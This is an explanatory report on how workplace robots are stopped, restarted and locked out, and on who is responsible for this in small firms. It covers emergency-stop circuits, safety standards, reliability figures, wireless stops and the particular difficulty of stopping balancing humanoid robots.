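# Who can stop a workplace robot: emergency stops, exception cases and responsibility in small firms

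## Stops, exceptions and the people involved

Workplace robots include arms bolted down beside a machine, wheeled vehicles that carry goods across a floor and, more recently, machines that walk. They stop often, and although many times they resume by themselves, some stops need a person to resolve a problem and a few are emergencies. An employer therefore has to decide in advance who may stop a robot, who may restart it, and who deals with situations it cannot handle alone. A large plant can give these jobs to different people, but in a firm of ten they may all fall to one person, or nobody may be assigned to them.

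A wholesaler might have nine staff and one driverless pallet truck. The truck halts in an aisle with its lights red and a strip of stretch film trailing from its forks. One worker is nearby and the owner is out. The worker phones the supplier, and a technician who cannot see the truck asks whether she has stopped it. She says yes because it is standing still.

The truck stopped because a scanner detected the film, not because she stopped it, and it will move again once the film is gone. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes a fatal accident that investigators believe began with a similar strip of plastic.

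### Pausing, stopping, locking out and restarting

A pause is the ordinary way to halt a robot's job, using its screen, app or control panel. It is enough for someone who wants to sweep the aisle in front of the robot, but it gives little protection to anyone who reaches into the machine. In a normal stop, according to *Types of stop* by the Danish mobile robot maker MiR, all moving parts stay connected to power. The screen on MiR's pallet truck shows the same interface as a PC, according to the company's *Control panel and display*, so a colleague in the office may be able to end a pause without seeing that someone is kneeling by the forks.

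Buttons marked "Stop" vary, though. MiR's *Safety functions overview* lists one on the control panel that does cut the power and apply the brakes, but less reliably than the emergency stop. MiR puts the button's chance of a dangerous failure at about 4.3 in a million per hour, about 77 times that of the emergency stop.

A protective stop halts the machine automatically when a laser scanner detects something in the zone ahead or a guard door opens. This keeps a vehicle from running into a person the scanner can detect, but the scanner's view has gaps. According to MiR's *General safety precautions*, the zones take no account of people's feet, and the robot cannot reliably detect glass, overhangs above the scanner or pallets below it.

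The larger problem with a protective stop is that the robot can start again by itself. MiR's robots resume two seconds after the zone clears. Omron's *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual* describes a robot that brakes as hard as it can, cuts power to its motors and waits at least two seconds. It then looks for a way around the obstacle and may turn and leave in another direction. A robot with its brakes on and no power to its motors can therefore be two seconds from moving. Bystanders cannot tell this from the lights on MiR's robots, which turn red in both protective and emergency stops.

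Opening a door in the fence often triggers a robot arm's stop, but whether this works can depend on the robot's mode. The OPC Foundation's *ProtectiveStopFunctionType ObjectType Definition*, part of a specification for exchanging data with robots, gives an example in which opening the door stops the arm in automatic mode but has no effect in manual mode. Arms can also start moving again unexpectedly. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a guide for inspectors from the US workplace safety agency, includes the case of a service worker who cleaned a sensor's reflector while the robot was in automatic mode. This triggered the signal for the robot to proceed, and it struck the worker.

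A person has to trigger an emergency stop, which takes one action and holds until someone deliberately releases it. On MiR's robots, the button cuts the power to all moving parts. This would protect the worker in the aisle from a truck that starts by itself when the film comes loose, but not from a colleague who releases the button and restarts the truck. Cutting the power also does not by itself make a raised load safe. MiR does not intend the button for daily use. It warns that a worn button may fail in a real emergency, and asks staff to use the robot's interface the rest of the time. The manufacturer of the vehicle in the Washington case, however, required an emergency stop every time before anyone removed an obstacle. A worker who moves from one make of truck to another therefore cannot safely assume that the same rule applies.

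Lockout protects a person whose hands are in the machine from an unexpected start. It gives stronger protection than an emergency stop but is far too slow for an emergency. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the US rule, defines it as fixing a lock to a device that physically blocks the energy supply, such as a disconnect switch. Push buttons and selector switches do not qualify. The person doing the work must also release or restrain any energy left in the machine. An emergency stop is therefore not lockout, and on a plain reading, neither is the "Locked" position of the key on MiR's pallet truck, which only blocks the wheels. Disconnecting the battery comes closer, provided nobody else can reconnect it. In one case in OSHA's guide, a worker was servicing an assembly robot without lockout when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm hit the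 worker's hand.

OSHA counts unjamming as servicing, so pulling off a strip of film falls under its lockout rule. Minor jobs are exempt if they are routine, repetitive and integral to production, and the employer protects the worker effectively in some other way. If a job does not fully meet the exemption, OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout* requires the employer to cut the machine's power and make any remaining energy safe. A small firm has to decide in advance whether the exemption covers the job, because nobody will look up the rule during a jam.

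Resetting a robot releases the stop and restarting it sets it moving, so both steps remove protection. Keeping them separate gives someone a second chance to check under the forks. After an emergency stop on a MiR robot, a person must release the button and then press a flashing Restart button. How well this protects people depends on how carefully that person checks. After a scanner stop, the robot resets and restarts itself, so nobody gets that second chance to check.

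MiR requires more than a button press for hands-on work on its pallet truck. According to MiR's *Operating the tiller* (the tiller is the steering handle), people first make sure that the robot is at a standstill and idle, and they may approach if its signal lights are off. They then press Stop and either take over with the tiller, disconnect the batteries, or turn the key to Maintenance or Locked. In Maintenance mode, according to MiR's *Operating the robot*, the truck leaves the fleet and cannot receive or carry out jobs. The worker can remove the key in any position and keep it in her pocket. The technician on the phone should have asked about these steps.

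### Who can do what to the robot

In the wholesaler's aisle, only the worker can physically reach the truck. She can press its buttons, turn its key and, if she knows how, disconnect its battery. MiR wants everyone who works near its robots to know how to trigger the emergency stop, but lets only trained operators drive them manually. Omron is stricter about moving a robot by hand, allowing only qualified people who have read the manual to do it. The brakes release only if the battery has power and someone has pressed an emergency stop. It is right to let everyone stop a robot but only a few people move it, although an untrained worker who stops a truck in a fire exit may then not be allowed to move it out of the way.

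The employer can do everything the worker can, and also decides who gets the training and the key, where the truck may run and whether it runs at all. A user can draw "forbidden zones" on a MiR robot's map, but these are not built to safety standards, so the employer needs a physical barrier to keep a truck away from a loading dock.

The maker usually decides in advance what each button does and how long the robot waits before it resumes. However, it may not sell a finished machine. MiR's *Product presentation* describes the pallet truck as "partly completed machinery" that someone must build into a complete system before use. This is the job of the integrator, the company that combines a robot with tools, guards and software into a working installation. An integrator can, for instance, wire a button on the wall to the robot's emergency stop circuit. Otherwise, the only buttons are on the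 truck, perhaps on the far side of the forks.

A robot rental company owns a machine that other people work beside. The company can send a technician, swap the robot or take it away. The contract and the software determine whether it can also access the controls over a network, and the customer should find this out before signing.

A remote operator watches, advises or drives the robot from off site. European law will soon define this role more clearly. The standards body CEN lists "supervisor" and "supervisory function" among the definitions new to the EU machinery regulation that applies from January 2027. According to the networking company HMS Networks, the supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely. Computer & Automation's *Forced to act* describes a function that can stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position. The main worry is the power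 to restart, because a remote operator may not see that someone's arm is under the forks. A partial solution is what OSHA's glossary calls a single point of control, which means that when one source controls the robot's motion, no other source can start the robot or override that control.

The technician on the phone could work for the integrator, the rental company or the manufacturer. If the supplier has a network link to the truck, that technician is also a remote operator, and the worker should ask whether anyone can move the truck over that link.

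### When the robot cannot carry on alone

An exception case is a situation the robot cannot resolve by itself. There may be a jam, such as film caught around the forks, or the load may have shifted or slipped off. The route may be blocked with no way round, in which case Omron's robot fails the job and waits for new orders from the fleet software. A robot may also lose track of where it is, meet another robot head-on, or lose its network connection and stand idle without instructions.

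Each of these cases brings a person up to the machine, often someone with other work waiting, even when there is no emergency. Swedish and Japanese studies cited in OSHA's guide found that many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during installation, testing, programming and maintenance. OSHA also lists time pressure as a source of danger and notes that workers sometimes put it on themselves.

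Repeated exceptions can also reveal an underlying problem. According to Omron's *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual*, a user who often has to move the robot by hand should change its route. By the same reasoning, a warehouse where film catches every week needs to fix its wrapping as well as improve its stop procedure. Someone has to keep count of the exceptions to notice such patterns.

### Why a small firm is different

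A small firm here means one with fewer than 50 staff, unless a source uses a different threshold. Its robot may be identical to one in a car plant, but fewer people work around it and each has more duties.

The owner of a small firm may be the employer, the robot's installer and the only person trained to restart it. OSHA's guide says that an employer who integrates a robot without outside help takes on the integrator's obligations. But the guide also describes a risk assessment by a team, with a leader who knows the application and colleagues with special expertise, and many small firms have no safety department to provide such a team. OSHA's lockout rule also requires an authorised employee other than the one using the lockout procedure to inspect it every year, so a firm with only one trained person has nobody to do the inspection.

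The number of people on shift matters more than paperwork. In the Washington accident, a second worker ran over and pressed the emergency stop, but too late. If someone working alone is pinned out of reach of the button, nobody is there to press it. In June, *A New Store in Hong Kong Has No Human Employees* (Landymore, 2026) described the extreme case, a convenience store open around the clock with a humanoid robot and no human staff. The people nearest the robot there are customers, who have not been trained by any employer.

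When a small firm leases a robot, the person who understands it best may work for the company that owns it and be reachable only during office hours.

The scene in the aisle raises five questions. Who can stop the truck, meaning who has a working button within reach and knows what it does? Will they press it when an order is waiting and the owner is likely to ask why the truck stood idle? Is the truck safe once it has stopped, or are the forks still up with somebody beneath them? Who may decide to restart it? If that decision is wrong, who is responsible: the worker, the owner, the supplier, or the company whose name is on the truck?

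The evidence on these questions varies widely in quality. Standards, manuals and statutes specify precisely what should happen. Accident investigations show in detail how stops failed, but in cases that came to notice because someone was hurt. Injury records and surveys cover far more workplaces, but in much less detail. Experiments test how people behave when a robot goes wrong in front of them, and companies with robots in service have published some of what they do when one gets stuck.

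## How an emergency stop works on robot arms and wheeled robots

A worker can press the red emergency stop button without knowing how it works, but whoever buys the robotic truck needs to know more, because two identical buttons can be connected to very different machinery, and no button stops a robot instantly.

### From the button to the brakes

Engineers split an emergency stop into detection (a device registers the press), evaluation (a controller turns the press into a command) and reaction (a device cuts the power). In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) go through a reference design that their employer, Siemens, publishes for its customers.

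In the usual design, a small current flows constantly through the emergency stop button's contacts. A press or a broken wire interrupts the current, which stops the machine. The German sensor maker Leuze specifies contacts with positive opening, so the force of the hand pulls them apart even if they have stuck. The Siemens design uses two channels, and an input module compares them. If only one opens, the module registers a fault.

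The button's signal goes to a safety controller, an industrial computer that tests itself continually and keeps the stop logic separate from the program that runs the robot's jobs. When the signal disappears, the controller switches off its outputs.

Those outputs hold two contactors closed. A contactor is a heavy-duty switch that an electromagnet keeps shut and a spring opens. The two are wired in series in the motors' power supply, so either can cut the power alone. A heavy current can weld one contactor's contacts together. The other would still stop the machine, but it would have no backup, so the controller checks whether both have opened. A demonstration circuit from the parts distributor DigiKey includes the same check.

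Many robots cut power to their motors without contactors. On the wheeled MiR250 robot, the emergency stop button switches off transistors inside the machine, according to MiR. Many robot arms have motor drives that can block the current themselves, a function called safe torque off.

Cutting the power does not by itself stop a moving arm or a rolling truck. Most arms and many wheeled robots have brakes that an electric current holds open and a spring closes when the current stops. The Siemens chain ends at the contactors, so someone else has to verify that the brakes work.

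In a test cell for a walking robot, Ding and colleagues set the input module's delay at 4 to 10 milliseconds and measured a delay of 15 to 40 milliseconds for the safety controller. Together these total about 50 milliseconds at most, so most of the stopping time is mechanical. A buyer who wants a shorter stop usually shortens it more by reducing the robot's speed or load than by choosing a faster controller.

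### Cutting the power at once, or braking first

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. In category 0 the power goes off at once. In category 1 the motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off. In category 2 the motors stop it the same way, but the power stays on.

An emergency stop may use category 0 or 1 but not 2. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024), which explains the same categories from the American standard NFPA 79, gives jogging as a use for category 2, because the operator wants the drive ready to move the machine forward slightly. Category 2 is unsuitable in an emergency because it leaves the motor's power on, and a powered motor stays still only as long as its electronics work correctly.

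A category 0 stop is probably the safest choice for a slow, light machine. On a fast arm, however, the brakes engage wherever the arm is, and it can leave its programmed path before it stops. A truck that stops too hard may throw its load. In Control Design's example of a rolling mill, a sudden loss of power leaves the metal sheet under tension and liable to break, while a category 1 stop reduces the tension gradually.

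A category 1 stop relies on the motors and their drives to do the braking, so if a drive has caused the emergency, it may not brake properly. A safety controller can detect this by monitoring whether the drive stops within a set period, as a sample program in *Safety application examples* does.

Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes two settings for a robot arm's emergency stop. Safe torque off corresponds to category 0, and "Safe Stop 1", the factory setting, corresponds to category 1. The protective stop can also use "Safe Stop 2", which leaves the power on. Someone at the firm or the integrator picks these settings from a menu and should record them.

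### What ISO 13850 requires

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the third edition of ISO 13850, sets the rules for the emergency stop as a whole. The function must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, so a robot whose emergency stop button does not work in manual mode breaks the standard. However, the stop must not interfere with other protection, such as a means of freeing a trapped person or putting out a fire.

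After an emergency stop, start commands must have no effect until a person deliberately resets the stop at the device, and the reset itself must not start the machine. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* (2020) also tells users of the company's arms to inspect the machine and find out why somebody pressed the button before they release it. The wiring doesn't enforce this inspection, and it is easy to skip when an order is waiting.

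The stop must also create no new danger, so some equipment may have to keep its power. ISO 13850 mentions magnetic chucks (magnets that hold a workpiece) and braking devices. An arm carrying steel plates with a magnetic gripper would drop them if the button cut all power.

Under a less well-known clause, people must be able to decide to press the emergency stop without having to think about the consequences. The clause is addressed to designers, but it matters a great deal to a small firm. If staff have heard that the button scrambles the robot's map or drops the load, they will hesitate, and the installation fails the clause however capable its electronics are.

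Under ISO 13850, the emergency stop is a complementary measure and may not replace guards or other safety functions. It also does not count as a way to prevent an unexpected start; lockout is used for that purpose.

BSI's *Safety of machinery. Emergency stop function. Principles for design* (2015) lists ISO 13850:2015 as current but under review. The current IEC 60204-1 is the sixth edition, published in 2016 and amended in September 2021, and Genorma's *IEC 60204-1:2016/AMD1:2021 ED6* (2021) shows a seventh edition in development. In late 2026, a supplier is up to date if it cites ISO 13850:2015 and IEC 60204-1:2016 with the 2021 amendment.

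### What changed for robots in 2025

For robot arms, ISO 10218 takes precedence over the general standards where they differ. Its 2025 edition changed how reliable a stop has to be. The previous edition required nearly all safety functions to reach performance level d with a two-channel design. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, each function now has its own default level, such as c for the emergency stop and d for the protective stop. A designer can use a different level after a fuller risk assessment.

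ISO 13850 allows the emergency stop button to be less reliable than the light curtain because the curtain has to work every time someone walks in, whereas the button is for when other things have gone wrong. Buyers should still ask for the actual figure. Doosan's emergency stop, for example, reaches level e, well above the default, and its protective stop reaches level d.

The redundant design is also no longer compulsory in every case. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview given before the revised standard was published, KEBA's safety specialists expected it to accept an alternative to redundancy with fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures in ten million hours, and asked whether this would lead to single-channel robots. Leuze notes that one channel may be enough for an emergency stop at level c. With one channel, a single stuck part can prevent the button from stopping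 the robot.

The new edition also requires a normal stop, for use at the end of a shift for example, that halts the robot safely without releasing its load. According to IBF Solutions, one purpose of this is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part for robot manufacturers, has a compulsory annex on measuring stopping time and distance. An integrator needs these measurements to place a guard, so they are worth requesting before buying the robot.

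This guidance is less useful to owners of wheeled robots, because the part of ISO (2025) for integrators excludes the movement of mobile platforms and driverless trucks. Ding and colleagues note that the standard for those is ISO 3691-4.

### Seven dangerous failures in a billion hours

A performance level grades how rarely a safety function fails dangerously, meaning that the machine would keep going when it should stop. The grades come from ISO 13849-1. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1*, a revised summary from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), describes the standard as completely modernised in 2023. Level c allows up to three dangerous failures in a million hours, level d up to one in a million, and level e fewer than one in ten million. A low enough rate is required, but the grade also depends on redundancy, self-testing and resistance to faults that affect both channels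 at once. The ordinary Stop button on MiR's pallet truck has a rate of about 4.3 dangerous failures in a million hours, which would limit it to level b at best.

Ding and colleagues give the figures for the Siemens chain under ISO 13849-1 and under a parallel standard, IEC 62061.

| Part of the chain | Dangerous failures per billion hours, ISO 13849-1 | Same, IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the button and its two channels | 0.91 | 0.12 |
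| Evaluation: input module, controller, output module | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Reaction: two monitored contactors | 1.45 | 7.30 |
| Whole chain | 7.35 | 12.4 |

The first total, 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, puts the chain well within the limit for performance level e. One such machine would run for about 15,500 years on average before a dangerous failure. Put more usefully, if 100,000 of them ran day and night, about six a year would develop a fault that could stop the button from working.

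The two columns describe the same hardware. For the contactors, the second method gives a failure rate five times that of the first, and it includes a cautious assumption that a tenth of failures affect both channels at once. Both methods give the top grade, but the gap between their results is a good reason not to rely on small differences between two suppliers' figures.

The calculation also leaves out most of what worries a small firm. It covers only the parts up to the contactors, so it excludes a worn brake. It assumes that the installer wired the button to the right machine, and it does not include how far the robot travels before it halts or whether anyone is close enough to press the button. The chance that nobody reaches the button in time is surely many thousands of times greater than seven in a billion.

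The figures also apply only to the particular components used, so a supplier cannot rely on the Siemens total for a different cabinet. Ding and colleagues warn that another installation needs its own calculation from the failure data of its own devices.

### Why the button cannot be the main protection

Guards and sensors have to stand far enough from the danger for the machine to stop before a person gets there. The traditional formula is

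S = K · T + C

where S is the separation distance, K the speed at which a person approaches, T the time from detection until the machine has stopped, and C an allowance for how far a hand can get through before the sensor reacts. For someone walking, K is 1,600 millimetres per second. If the machine needs half a second to stop and C is zero, S is 1,600 × 0.5 = 800 millimetres, or 0.8 metres.

C can be zero for a light curtain fine enough to detect an object 14 millimetres across. The older formula that Ding and colleagues use adds eight millimetres to C for each millimetre above 14, so a curtain that only detects objects at least 30 millimetres across has to stand 128 millimetres further away.

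Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives a longer version of the formula, in force since November 2024, as S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z. D<sub>DS</sub> replaces C and, as Controls, Drives & Automation explains, covers reaching over, through and under the sensor's field. Z is a margin for factors such as measurement error and fading brakes. If both are zero, the distance is still 0.8 metres, but a designer now has to justify setting them to zero. A designer who measures T must use the longest of ten measurements.

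For robot cells, the 2025 robot standard cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date, and under the robot standard's own rules only that edition applies. An integrator may therefore use the older formula for a new arm, though it would be sensible to check the result against the newer formula.

A moving robot needs more room because it comes towards the person, and the 2024 formula adds a term for this. If a wheeled robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second, its electronics need 0.1 seconds to respond, and its brakes then slow it at a constant rate to a stop in 0.4 seconds, it rolls 0.15 metres before the brakes act and 0.3 metres while they do. This raises the required distance from 0.8 to 1.25 metres. A heavily loaded truck would probably need more.

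If a person with a stop button replaces the scanner and takes two seconds to notice the problem, reach the button and press it, the robot travels 1.5 × 2 = 3 metres before the press and 0.45 metres after it. It needs 3.45 metres to stop, compared with 0.45 metres after detection by the scanner, and hits anyone in its path within those 3.45 metres.

The two seconds allowed for pressing the button are an assumption. Somebody with a hand already on it might need half a second, in which case the truck still travels 1.2 metres before stopping, and somebody facing the other way might need five. Better components would shorten the distance only slightly, because the truck covers nearly all of it before the person presses the button. Reducing the speed helps much more. An arm in manual mode at 250 millimetres per second, the robot standard's limit for reduced speed, moves only half a metre in two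 seconds, so a button in the programmer's hand is far more useful there than beside a truck at full speed.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the new ISO 13855, lists the safeguards whose position it governs, including light curtains, scanners, pressure mats and interlocked guards. The list does not include emergency stop buttons. Its positioning formula counts time from the moment a device detects a person, which a button cannot do. Even for sensors, the formula does not account for people who run, jump or fall.

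The button is still needed for hazards that sensors miss. A scanner may not detect a strip of film that is dragging a rack along, and a light curtain cannot help someone the arm has already pinned. In such cases, a late stop can still limit the injury.

### Where the buttons go and what they stop

According to the switch maker IDEC, ISO 13850 calls for an emergency stop button at each operator station, unless the risk assessment shows it is unnecessary, and anywhere else the assessment shows one is needed. Control Design suggests putting buttons at entrances, exits and places where people and machines work together, where workers can see and reach them without climbing over anything. Leuze gives a mounting height of 0.6 to 1.7 metres above the floor. The button should be red on a yellow background, with no text label. Any arrows showing which way to twist it for release should be discreet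 because, according to IDEC, some workers mistake them for instructions on how to trigger the stop.

Before paying for a robot truck with emergency stop buttons mounted on it, the owner of a nine-person wholesaler could stand in each spot where the truck might pin someone and check whether a button is within reach. If not, a wall button, a wireless stop or a different route may solve the problem.

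Every emergency stop button has a span of control, the set of machines that it halts. The span matters even with only one truck if that truck parks at a conveyor. If the truck's button leaves the conveyor running, boxes keep arriving at the stopped truck.

The choice is harder with a fleet. Conductix sells a radio system in which one transmitter can stop every vehicle that carries a receiver. With a single button for everything, a frightened worker doesn't have to work out which truck is which. But each press interrupts the whole fleet's work, so people may hesitate to halt eight trucks because of one. Conductix advertises that the whole fleet can restart instantly afterwards, which reduces downtime but is dangerous if someone has checked only the truck that caused the alarm. A small firm with a few trucks is probably best served by a fleet-wide stop in a fixed place, a separate button on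 each truck, and a system that requires someone to restart each truck individually.

### Wireless stops, phone apps and worn buttons

A wired emergency stop button signals a stop by breaking a circuit. A wireless one transmits a message many times a second, and a watchdog timer in the receiver stops the machine if the next message does not arrive in time. A flat battery or a dead radio link therefore stops the machine, which is a nuisance but safer than letting it run without a working stop button.

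The Dutch technology industry association FME (2024) puts the longest permissible gap in the signal at half a second, or less if the risk analysis requires it. The handset must show clearly whether it has a connection, and it must not disable any other emergency stop. After losing the signal, the machine may make a controlled stop instead of an emergency stop. Half a second is long for a moving truck, which at 1.5 metres per second travels 0.75 metres before braking begins. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, messages took 30 to 39 milliseconds and the watchdog timed out after at most 192 milliseconds, in which a truck at that speed would travel 0.29 metres.

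They limited the delay by confining the robot to a single radio access point. A truck that moves around a warehouse switches between access points, and each switch can delay a message. The installer then has to accept more false stops or set a longer watchdog time, and a firm tired of false stops will be tempted to set a longer time. Anyone who does so should recalculate the distances that depend on it.

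According to BSI, the standard for cableless controls covers operator stations but not radio links between other parts of a machine, so a supplier's reference to "the wireless standard" may cover less than it seems to. iTeh Standards' *prEN IEC 62745:2025* (2025) presents a draft revision that includes cybersecurity requirements, which a wireless stop needs.

A phone app that only pauses the robot is not a wireless emergency stop, even if its screen shows a big red circle. The phone may be locked, out of range or out of reach, and an ordinary app won't stop the robot if the connection drops. The supplier should be able to state the performance level of any remote stop and its watchdog time, which is how long the signal can be lost before the robot is stopped. If the app has neither, the firm can use it for ordinary pauses but should keep it out of the emergency instructions.

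For ordinary pauses, it is better than the red button. MiR's warning about worn buttons is supported by the reliability calculation, in which the failure rate of an electromechanical part depends on how many operations it can survive and how often people use it. A worker who presses the emergency stop forty times a day to get past the truck uses up in months the number of presses that the designer may have expected to last many years. The calculated level then no longer applies to that button. Telling staff not to press the button is a poor remedy, since it may also make them hesitate in an emergency. They need a normal stop that is just as easy to reach, and somebody who tests the red button regularly and replaces it when it sticks.

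## Stopping robots that balance or run on AI models

After an emergency stop, a robot arm or pallet truck has no power and stays where it is. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance. If a button cuts the power in mid-stride, the robot falls, possibly onto the person who pressed it.

Safety standards for machinery assume that a machine without power is harmless, but a walking robot is safe only when it is standing still and balanced. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap. Software has to bring the robot to a balanced standstill and keep it there. A software crash, a lost sensor or a hard shove can still make the robot fall after it has stopped.

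Some other robots share this problem with humanoids. ISO's draft standard *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including some with four legs and some with wheels.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version of Digit, the American company's two-legged warehouse robot, that relied on an external safety controller. Digit fell if communication failed, which created a new danger. The company then put a safety controller inside the robot and added a controlled category 1 stop, which also works when Digit loses contact.

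### Why a harder stop can be more dangerous

Ding and colleagues point out that stopping a walking robot too abruptly can push it past the point where it can recover its balance, making it fall.

How quickly a walking robot can stop safely depends on where it is in its stride. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the floor, but if one foot is in the air, it generally has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stop. The same button can therefore produce stops of different lengths, and whoever positions a guard has to plan for the long ones.

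A robot that stops on its feet also keeps using its battery. Agility's newest model has a battery that lasts 90 minutes, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Unless a stopped robot sits down by itself, somebody has to seat or support it before the battery runs out or the robot is locked out, because a standing robot falls when it loses power.

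### The Siemens test cell

In August 2026, Ding and colleagues published a feasibility study that used a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robot walked between two workstations along a conveyor, in a space of about 3 by 1.5 metres, and picked up and put down a one-inch cube. The conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

The curtain and an emergency stop button both sent signals to a safety controller, which sent its stop command by radio to a program on the robot's computer. That program signaled the balancing software to stop the robot and keep it standing. The system had no contactors to cut the power. After any stop, a person had to clear the curtain or release the button and then confirm on a screen before the robot could move again.

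The response time has six parts. Some of the figures come from data sheets or settings, and the engineers measured the others.

| Stage | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module registers the signal | 4–10 ms | Setting |
| Safety controller decides | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| Radio message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms, with a watchdog limit of 192 ms | Measurement and setting |
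| Robot's computer receives the command | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | Measurement from video |

The worst-case total is about 1.1 seconds, and the robot's own stop accounts for nine-tenths of it. If the radio message takes as long as the watchdog allows, the total is closer to 1.3 seconds.

At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person covers 1.6 × 1.1 = 1.76 metres in that time, so the light curtain has to stand at least that far from the nearest point the robot can reach. This distance is more than the width of the cell, and it doesn't include the allowance for a reaching hand.

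The formula also leaves out the robot's own movement towards the curtain. At an assumed walking speed of 0.5 metres per second, the robot could cover up to another 0.55 metres, which raises the distance to 2.31 metres. Ding and colleagues limited this movement by fixing the robot's stopping points and speed. The formula does not allow for a fall either, and a robot that topples can hit someone about its own height away. A small workshop may not have that much free floor space.

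### Twelve lost connections

The engineers also tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They switched off the radio access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the access point's wired connection and stopped the safety controller's processor, three times each. In all twelve trials the G1 came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. These stops can take longer than 1.1 seconds because the watchdog timer has to run out first.

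This is a clear improvement on the early Digit, but twelve trials cannot rule out a serious weakness. A robot that falls in one of every five such stops would still complete twelve in a row without falling about 7% of the time.

Ding and colleagues also planned trials in which something broke the light curtain while the robot was walking, picking up the cube or putting it down, and trials in which somebody pressed the button. They published the timings above but not how often the robot stayed upright in those trials. They left four things to a follow-up study: the rate of false stops, repeated restarts, tolerance of lost radio messages, and stopping distance at different speeds. A buyer would need most of these results before letting such a robot work near staff.

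### The part that nobody could certify

Established methods can assess the chain from the light curtain to the safety controller's output. Ding and colleagues could not certify the rest, from the robot's receiver through its balancing software to the moment the robot stops.

The G1's complete stop function has no performance level, partly because the robot's computer is ordinary commercial hardware without a safety rating. Its balancing software is also proprietary, and nobody has established how often it fails dangerously, how many of its own faults it detects or what it does when one occurs. In the Siemens reference design for ordinary machines, two contactors with a known failure rate carry out the stop, but the G1 has no equivalent figure. The engineers also left the calculation for the other parts of the stop function in this particular cell to later work.

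When a supplier quotes performance level e for a humanoid's emergency stop, the rating may therefore cover only the button and the controller. The buyer should ask whether it also covers the robot staying upright.

The stop category is also unsettled. Ding and colleagues tentatively say the halt resembles category 1, but they did not establish whether or when the power shuts off. If it stays on, the stop looks more like category 2, which the electrical standard does not allow for an emergency stop.

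### Predicting whether a stop will work

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (March 2026), Sun, Pan and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens tried to predict from moment to moment whether a humanoid could still stop safely. They gave a G1 humanoid a fixed stopping routine that ends with both feet planted and both arms raised alongside the body. They counted a moment as "stoppable" if the routine was likely enough to reach that posture without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint exceeding its limit.

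Testing this on a real robot would wreck it, so the researchers used a simulator. They recorded the robot's position and movement at many moments as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. They then started the simulator from each moment, ran the stopping routine and noted whether it succeeded. They trained a neural network to predict the outcome, and in each further round they took more samples from the kinds of moments the network had predicted wrongly.

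After 17 rounds and 7,339 samples, the network recognised 87.9% of the unsafe moments in simulation and 94.3% of the safe ones. A network trained on about as many evenly spaced samples recognised only 78.3% of the unsafe moments, but with 12,564 such samples it recognised 89.2%. The new method's main advantage was therefore that it needed less data.

For the test on the physical G1, the researchers recorded five new runs of the job. The network caught 94.1% of the unsafe moments but wrongly flagged 30% of the safe ones. The stops still ran in simulation. An augmented reality headset projected virtual surroundings onto the scene, so the robot could "collide" with them without damage.

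In evenly spaced samples from the simulated job, the stopping routine ended in a collision or a fall about 28% of the time. In most failures, the robot's upper body hit something while its legs were still, and the risk was highest during picking and placing. A posture that is safe in an open aisle can be unsafe beside a conveyor, so somebody has to check the stopping posture at each workstation.

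Sun and colleagues argue that their network can meet SIL 2, a reliability grade for safety functions, because it caught more than 99% of unsafe moments at its most cautious setting. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that network, concluded later that year that such a tool can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable safety argument.

The later conclusion is sounder. The 99% is a share of simulated test cases, not a rate of dangerous failures over time, and it leaves out hardware failures. It also holds only when conditions resemble the training data. When Sun and colleagues raised the floor friction in the simulator, the share of unsafe moments that the network caught fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot tripped in ways that were new to the network. New rubber mats might have a similar effect in a real workshop. The cautious setting also flagged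 38% of the safe moments as unsafe.

Such a predictor could still be a useful addition, because it could trigger a stop before the robot reaches a position from which it cannot stop. It should not be able to delay a stop that a person has triggered.

### A standard still in draft

Three existing standards come close to covering these machines, but each leaves a gap. According to BSI, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces.

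ISO 25785-1 should fill the gap. ISO lists it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means committee members are still commenting on it. A wider vote and publication are still to come. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that a German and European edition is also planned. The Robot Report earlier forecast that humanoid standards would take 18 to 36 months. Until ISO publishes ISO 25785-1, no supplier can truthfully claim that a robot conforms to the finished standard.

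The draft covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it would not apply to a humanoid serving customers in a small shop. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. Part 1 deals with the robot itself, and the rules for building one into a workplace will come in Part 2.

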